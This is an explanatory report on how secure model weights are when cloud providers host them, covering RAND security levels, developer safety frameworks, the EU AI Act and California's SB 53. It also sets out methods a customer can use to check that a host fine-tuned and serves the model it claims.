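| SL5 | The most capable of those organisations, when the theft is a top priority |

A company could meet Anthropic's ASL-3 without reaching RAND's SL3, because a key goal of SL3 is to reduce the risk from insiders, and ASL-3 did not cover insiders who had access to the relevant systems.

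The RAND study does not settle who counts as an insider. One participant in the LessWrong thread searched it and found that it almost always mentions only employees when it discusses insiders. The search also turned up the phrase "insider threats (e.g., company employees)", where the "e.g." means that other people could count too.

RAND advises developers to keep copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and to reduce the number of people with access, and cloud hosting works against both. A thief needs only one copy, so a developer that reached SL4 in its own offices would gain little if a host kept another copy at SL2.

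A company may not be able to reach SL5, the highest security level, on its own. When Anthropic (2026) explained why it had rewritten its policy, it cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic's recommendations for its most dangerous models therefore refer to SL4.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the hosts

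By late 2025, at least twelve companies had published policies on the most serious risks from their models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, lists security for model weights among the elements the policies share. But the policies differ in what they promise about weights outside the developer's own systems.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires stronger security once a model reaches its "High" capability level. The controls include strict limits on access, isolated environments for sensitive models, and checks on suppliers. The framework has no separate criterion for weights in a partner's environment, even though Microsoft holds OpenAI's weights under licence.

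Under that licence, theft by Microsoft staff would mean using the weights outside the agreed terms. OpenAI's framework does not explain how OpenAI would detect such use.

The framework requires OpenAI to consider a new risk assessment when a significant change in how it deploys a model, such as enabling fine-tuning, makes the earlier one unreliable. This requirement concerns what customers could do with a tuned model, not who at Microsoft could copy the base weights.

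Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, uses RAND's scale directly. Its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 recommends a RAND level for each dangerous capability, with higher levels for models that could automate AI research. This makes its goals easier to compare with an outside standard than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. The framework has no counterpart to Anthropic's old partner criterion either, but Google needs one less because Gemini on Vertex AI stays on Google's own machines. Copies that run on customers' premises are an exception.

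Amazon and Microsoft also have frameworks, both on METR's list, but they wrote them mainly for models they develop themselves. If Amazon promises to protect the weights of its Nova models, Anthropic cannot infer from that how Amazon protects Claude.

### The European Union

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required the "provider" of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The provider is normally the company that develops the model and puts it on the market under its own name. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

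If Claude runs in an Amazon data centre, Anthropic can't satisfy the physical infrastructure requirement by securing its own offices. It has to get the necessary protection from Amazon, presumably by contract.

Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025. Its security commitment requires signatories to state which attackers they intend to stop, including outsiders and insiders, and to put suitable protections in place. An appendix details these protections, which include a register of every device and location that holds the weights, encryption in storage and in transit, and, where appropriate, confidential computing. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that draws mainly on this part of the Code, is written from the viewpoint of a hypothetical developer.

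A cloud host does not take on these duties merely by hosting someone else's model. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have signed the Code, but as providers of their own models. Other EU rules require cloud companies to manage risks to their networks but set no specific protections for model weights. To keep the Code's register of locations, Anthropic would need AWS to tell it which machines hold Claude.

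The appendix refers to "unreleased" weights, which almost certainly include those of a model already on sale. The main commitment requires protection to continue until the developer makes the weights available for download or securely deletes them, and selling access to Claude involves neither.

The security commitment exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, and this exemption may matter more in practice. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about a year, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates, many closed models will qualify while customers are still using them. Hosts have mostly offered fine-tuning for smaller or older models, which are the most likely to qualify. The Act's own duty has no such exemption, but a small model such as Claude 3 Haiku may never have counted as a systemic risk.

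### Could fine-tuning make the customer a provider?

A customer who changes a model substantially can become a provider too. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set an indicative threshold for this at one third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the customer can't find out or estimate that figure, which is likely for a closed model, the guidelines use a fixed threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, it is one third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

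No ordinary fine-tuning job comes close. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. Suppose a closed model had 100 billion parameters, and the bank from the earlier examples used the largest training file that AWS allowed for Haiku, 10,000 examples of about 32,000 tokens each:

one pass over the file = 6 × 10¹¹ × 3.2 × 10⁸ ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations

The bank would have to repeat that pass more than 17,000 times to reach the threshold. Training an adapter takes somewhat less computing power per pass, so the bank would need even more passes.

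This is a sensible result, because a bank that exceeded the threshold could have duties for weights it can't see that are stored on machines it can't inspect. Below the threshold, the developer remains the provider of the model. The bank may still have other duties under the Act for how it uses its tuned model.

### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its security provision applies to large frontier developers, meaning companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they secure "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer by internal or external parties.

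The law requires Anthropic's framework to deal with both internal and external parties, so the requirement applies whether or not an Amazon executive who stole Claude's weights would count as an insider. But the law sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer could accurately describe weak security and still comply with this part.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google have duties under SB 53 only if they qualify as developers, and those duties concern their own models. Hosting another company's model does not make them developers. The bank would not become a frontier developer by fine-tuning Claude or Gemini, because the threshold is based on the computing power a company has itself used, or intends to use, for training.

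The word "unreleased" is less clear here than in the EU Code because the statute doesn't define it. It could mean weights that the developer has not published, which would include those of Claude and GPT. It could also mean the weights of models that are not yet on the market, in which case the duty would end at launch. The first reading is more convincing. "Unreleased" describes the weights rather than the model, the statute has a separate term, "deploy", for making a model available, and the risk of theft continues after launch.

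For Anthropic, the difference may have little practical effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail how it plans to comply with the law. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, its Frontier Compliance Framework covers how it protects model weights and does not limit this to unreleased ones. The Responsible Scaling Policy is separate and voluntary.

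The separation affects disputes like Habryka's. If Anthropic failed to follow its voluntary policy, it would mainly risk its reputation. SB 53 requires the company to follow its compliance framework and forbids materially false statements about doing so, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A specific promise about cloud partners would bind Anthropic more strongly if it were in the compliance framework, but the law also gives companies a reason to word such promises cautiously.

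SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury, so a developer could lose its weights from a host's data centre without having to report it under this rule. If the host discovered the theft, any duty to warn the developer would have to come from their contract. Before the law passed, eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* listed weight leaks as an example of a reportable incident, with a deadline of 15 days, or 24 hours in urgent cases, but the final law is narrower.

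| Rule | Who bears the duty? | Does it bind a cloud host directly? | Does it cover a closed model on sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The provider of a model with systemic risk | Not for hosting another company's model | Yes, though the Code exempts models weaker than an open-weight one |
| Commission's one-third threshold | A customer whose training exceeds it | No | Yes, but ordinary fine-tuning falls far below the threshold |
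| SB 53 | A large frontier developer | Not for hosting another company's model | Probably, if "unreleased" means unpublished |

Anthropic's earlier policy proposal, *Frontier Model Security*, recommended making certain security practices a condition of government contracts for both AI companies and cloud providers. These practices included requiring two people to approve sensitive changes and using a secure development process that lets others trace a model back to its maker. Because a few cloud companies supply much of the industry's computing power, Anthropic expected these conditions to work much like general regulation and to take effect sooner.

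## What a customer can check about a tuned model

When a fine-tuning job finishes, the host gives the bank from the earlier examples a job report, a chart of the loss and an endpoint it can send prompts to. These imply four separate claims, some of which the bank can test much better than others.

| Claim | What the bank can test from outside | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The host started from the base model the bank named | Whether the untuned model's endpoint behaves consistently | That the training job loaded the same model |
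| The host trained it as described | Whether the model learned anything from the bank's file | The method, the settings and the number of passes |
| The endpoint runs the model that the job produced | Whether it knows what the file contains, and whether it changes later | That every request reaches that model |
| The examples went nowhere else | Almost nothing | Nearly everything |

A smoothly falling loss curve is weak evidence that the provider trained the model as requested. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that a dishonest provider could skip training steps, change the settings or invent the records.

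The bank can check the reported loss itself if the endpoint returns log probabilities (logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to tokens), which are needed to calculate it. If the host reports a validation loss of 0.69 and the bank calculates 1.61 on the same examples, the endpoint is probably not running the model the host reported on. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) found that only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

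### Comparing two sets of answers

To check which model an endpoint runs, an auditor can compare its answers with those of a copy known to be genuine. Answers vary by chance, so a few differences mean nothing. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for whether two collections of answers differ by more than chance would explain:

1. Choose about 25 prompts. Theirs asked the model to continue short passages from Wikipedia in five languages.
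2. Collect about ten answers to each prompt from the endpoint, and ten from the reference copy.
3. Compare the answers to each prompt in pairs, counting the positions where both have the same token. This count is the kernel, the test's measure of similarity.
4. Calculate the distance between the two collections:

   distance = average similarity within the endpoint's answers + average similarity within the reference's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two

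5. Shuffle all the answers together, split them at random and calculate the distance again, many times. If very few of the shuffled distances are as large as the real one, say fewer than 1%, reject the idea that the models are the same.

Suppose two answers from the same source match at 12 positions on average, and answers from different sources match at 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If both sources ran the same model in the same way, the distance would be close to zero.

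In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect models that had been quantised (stored at lower precision to save memory) or watermarked. It also detected the change in a Llama model more than half the time after one pass of full fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models, run by nine companies in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. All of Azure's endpoints passed, while three of Bedrock's four failed on at least one type of task. Together AI also passed every test, and the paper discloses that Liang co-founded the company. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

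A failed test doesn't prove that a company swapped the model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found large distances between copies of the same model, even at a reputable provider, and attributed them to differences in the software that runs it. A pass isn't conclusive either, because the test in that paper had less than a 20% chance of detecting quantisation in smaller models.

### Closed models have no trusted copy

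The Llama audit worked because Meta publishes the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can produce reference answers. A customer can't do this for Claude, GPT or Gemini. Some newer tests have the same limitation. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses queries designed to be hard for a dishonest provider to recognise and reroute, but the auditor still needs to run a genuine copy of the model locally. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) can detect an endpoint that swaps the model on 10% of requests. The audit takes a few hundred requests, costs cents, and did not raise excessive false alarms on 26 honest endpoints. But it scores the answers on the auditor's own machine, which presumably requires the model's weights.

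A customer can instead use the same model on another cloud as the reference, but infrastructure bugs can make this comparison misleading. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. The first sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. The second caused errors such as Thai characters in English answers, and the third sometimes dropped the most likely next token.

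| Platform | Sonnet 4 requests sent to the wrong servers | The other two bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own service | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | Affected several models |
| Amazon Bedrock | 0.18% at the peak | No effect |
| Google's Vertex AI | Less than 0.0004% | No effect |

A customer who compared Claude on Bedrock with Claude on Anthropic's own service that August could have found a real difference and wrongly concluded that Amazon was running another model. The fault on Bedrock would have been almost impossible to find. At a rate of 0.18%, an average of 0.45 out of 250 test requests would have gone to the wrong server, compared with 40 at a rate of 16%. Anthropic's own evaluations also failed to detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

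AWS says that Anthropic can't see Bedrock's logs, so AWS must have either supplied the Bedrock figure or given Anthropic some traffic statistics.

The other substitute is an earlier sample from the same endpoint. It can show that something has changed, but not which model was there originally. Chauvin and colleagues send the letter "x", ask for one token back and record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. The values fluctuate, so they average several requests before comparing them with earlier ones. In tests on open-weight models, the method could detect a single step of full fine-tuning. They estimated that hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' method.

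All the tested methods had difficulty detecting low-rank adaptation, which is how Azure and Vertex AI tune models. This matters less if the bank's fine-tuning changes the model's answers a lot, as training it to reply with one-word labels would.

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 live endpoints for more than four months. They detected two changes across four endpoints on Azure, but their method can't distinguish a new model from new software or chips.

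*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) tests endpoints that don't return log probabilities by asking for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100, in four languages. The distribution of answers differs between models, so it works as a fingerprint. Bruckner found that one company's supposedly proprietary flagship model was indistinguishable from an open-weight Qwen model. In *KBF* (2026), an auditor records a fingerprint from a reference endpoint and later compares it with one from a suspect endpoint.

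Some of this research, such as *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), examines whether resellers of access to well-known models deliver what they advertise. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have less to gain than resellers from deliberately substituting a different model, and much more to lose, so their customers are more likely to encounter an unannounced change or a bug.

### Did the model learn from the file?

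A tuned model usually has only one endpoint, so the customer can compare it only with its base model and its own past answers. But the customer also knows what was in the training file, which nobody else outside the service should know.

*vTune* (Zhang, Potti and Goldblum, 2024) describes a way to test whether the host did any training. The customer adds a few examples that teach the model an unusual response to a particular prompt, then checks whether the finished model gives that response. The test took as few as 1,600 extra tokens and no more than ten requests, and typically cost $1 to $3 on popular fine-tuning services. The p-values were around 10⁻⁴⁵, so an untuned model would essentially never pass by luck.

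Passing the test shows that the file reached a training program and that the endpoint runs a model trained on it. It does not show that the host trained on the data three times rather than once, or that it started from the right base model. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *Trusting What You Cannot See* that the method catches only a provider that skips fine-tuning completely.

A failed test is harder to interpret, as an earlier study of commercial services shows. *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) used OpenAI's own service and Vertex AI to teach models four kinds of facts: recent news, details about invented people, renamed functions in a programming library, and updated medical guidelines. It measured memorisation by asking the tuned models the training questions again, then asked reworded or related questions to see whether the models could use what they had learned. GPT-4o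 graded the answers.

| Test | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, same question | 100% | 100% | 0% | 6% |
| News, reworded | 98% | 56% | 0% | 0% |
| Invented people, same question | 100% | 91% | 4% | 5% |
| Invented people, reworded | 89% | 19% | 2% | 1% |
| Renamed code, same question | 100% | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| Renamed code, used in a program | 18% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
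| Medical update, same question | 96% | 72% | 16% | 26% |
| Medical update, applied to a patient | 54% | 30% | 16% | 22% |

OpenAI's models memorised nearly everything but often couldn't apply it. They also learned some facts too rigidly. After learning the temperature at a baseball game in September 2024, a model gave the same temperature for that date in 2030, when the correct answer was that the temperature couldn't be known.

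The Gemini models barely memorised anything, even after 30 passes over some of the data. There are several possible explanations:

- The method may have been too weak. Google let customers choose the adapter size, while OpenAI did not say whether it used adapters at all, so the two services may have trained in quite different ways.
- The settings may have been wrong for the task. Wu and colleagues kept the default learning rate and adapter size. They tried other learning rates and batch sizes only on a small scale, and saw no improvement.
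- The data may have been unsuitable. Each training set was small, with short answers. The researchers tried other formats, but only on OpenAI's models.
- Gemini's earlier training may have got in the way. When asked about invented people, it mostly replied that no such person existed, and Wu and colleagues suspect that tuning couldn't overcome this habit.

A customer would also see a score of zero if the tuning job had never run. That probably wasn't the case here. The researchers had removed medical questions that a model already answered correctly, so Gemini 1.5 Flash's 26% suggests it learned something. These models are now old, and the results are little evidence of how well Gemini 3 can be tuned. But a bad result is still hard to explain, because the customer still can't see inside the job.

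### Proofs of training

Jin and colleagues designed a system called AFTUNE to let customers check the training itself, even when they may not see the model's weights. It divides a training run into blocks of a few layers and a few training steps each. The host stores the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends the customer their hashes. After training, the customer picks some blocks at random. An enclave on the host's side reruns them and reports whether the results match, so the weights stay with the host.

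This made full fine-tuning of Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, 11% to 28% slower and required 179 to 304 gigabytes of storage for every 2,048 examples. If storage grew in proportion, a 10,000-example job would need at least 870 gigabytes, though training an adapter would probably need less. Checking a block took between 30 seconds and about two minutes. If the host had tampered with 10% of the blocks and the customer checked 10 of 1,000, the chance of catching it would be about 65%.

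AFTUNE could test three of the bank's four claims, including whether the endpoint runs the trained model. But it needs a published hash of the base model to start from. This could work well on Bedrock, where Anthropic could publish the hash and AWS would have to match it.

In *ReplayAudit*, Xia and colleagues have the auditor rerun selected training steps on its own machine. To test this, they fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model for 100 steps and planted false records. An audit of ten randomly chosen steps found one of the false records on the eighth check. The audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 for training. The record-keeping slowed training of models this size by 13% to 50%, mostly because the host has to use slower software that gives exactly the same result every time.

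The auditor needs the model's weights and the training examples, so a bank couldn't audit a closed model this way. Anthropic could in principle audit AWS, since it has the weights, but it would also need the customer's examples, which AWS promises not to share.

A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this conflict, because it keeps both the weights and the examples hidden. *VeriLoRA* (2025) describes itself as the first such system for low-rank adaptation. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), producing a proof took about 17 seconds per training step for an adapter of rank 8, and 31 seconds for rank 16. At rank 8, 1,000 steps would add nearly five hours. Checking the final proof took less than a fifth of a second on a laptop. But the scheme assumes a public base model, so it would need changes to work with Claude or Gemini.

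AWS, Microsoft and Google don't appear to offer any of these proofs to their fine-tuning customers.

### What audits and certificates cover

No test of an endpoint can show that the bank's training examples went nowhere else. The bank has to rely on the host's contractual promises, any access logs it can get, and outside audits.

The two most common documents are SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm assesses a company's controls for security and, if the company chooses, for confidentiality, privacy and other areas. A Type 1 report covers the design of those controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. An ISO 27001 certificate shows that a company has a system for managing information security. A certificate for ISO 42001, a newer standard, shows that it has one for managing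 AI.

These documents are most useful for questions about people and procedures. An auditor might sample staff who had access to customer data and check that someone approved each person's access. But the auditor doesn't rerun the bank's job, compare the base weights with the developer's copy or confirm that the endpoint serves the right adapter.

The bank should check what a report covers before relying on it. A cloud company's report may cover hundreds of services but leave out a preview feature or a new region. A company can also exclude its suppliers' controls, so a developer's report might not cover the cloud host that holds its weights. SOC 2 reports usually list tasks the customer must do, such as managing its users' permissions.

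Hardware attestation could give more direct evidence of which software handled the examples, if a host offered it for tuning jobs.

### A check before and after a job

Suppose the bank wants to tune Gemini 3.5 Flash to sort its messages. It could run the following check for little more than the cost of the tuning job.

Before the job:

1. Set aside 200 labelled messages that won't be in the training file, and record how many the base model sorts correctly.
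2. Write ten questions about invented things, such as "What is the reference number for Orvelith Dantrume?", and give each a random three-digit answer. Ask the base model all ten. It should get them wrong.
3. Add the questions and answers to the training file, in several wordings each.
4. Choose 25 ordinary prompts unrelated to the bank's work, and save ten answers to each from the base model. Do this again a few days later and compare the two sets, to make sure that the test doesn't raise an alarm when nothing has changed.

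After the tuning job, the bank sends the same 200 messages to the new endpoint. If the base model sorted 150 of them correctly and the tuned model sorts 180, the improvement is very unlikely to be luck.

The invented questions test whether the model learned from this particular file. An untuned model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing each number. The chance of getting at least three out of ten is about

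120 × (1/1,000)³ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁷

or one in eight million. Three correct answers are therefore strong evidence that the endpoint runs a model trained on the bank's file. If the model gets none, the bank should try more passes over the data or a larger adapter before accusing Google of anything, given how little the older Gemini models memorised.

The bank then collects 250 answers to the ordinary prompts from the tuned model. Comparing them with the base model's answers may show a difference, but a small adapter might not change unrelated answers enough to notice. The 250 answers are mainly useful as a baseline for later checks. The bank can repeat the prompts every month and run Gao and colleagues' test at the 1% level, which should give a false alarm about once in 100 months. Each round would cost about 15 cents at 50 tokens per answer and $12 per million output tokens, the GPT-4.1 price that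 Chauvin and colleagues used. If the test detects a change, the bank should run its 200 messages again to see whether the change matters, and ask Google what happened.

The bank should keep the invented questions secret and occasionally test new base models on them. If a model answers them correctly, someone has trained it on the bank's file. The file may still have leaked even if no model does, because the test can't detect a copy that nobody has used for training.
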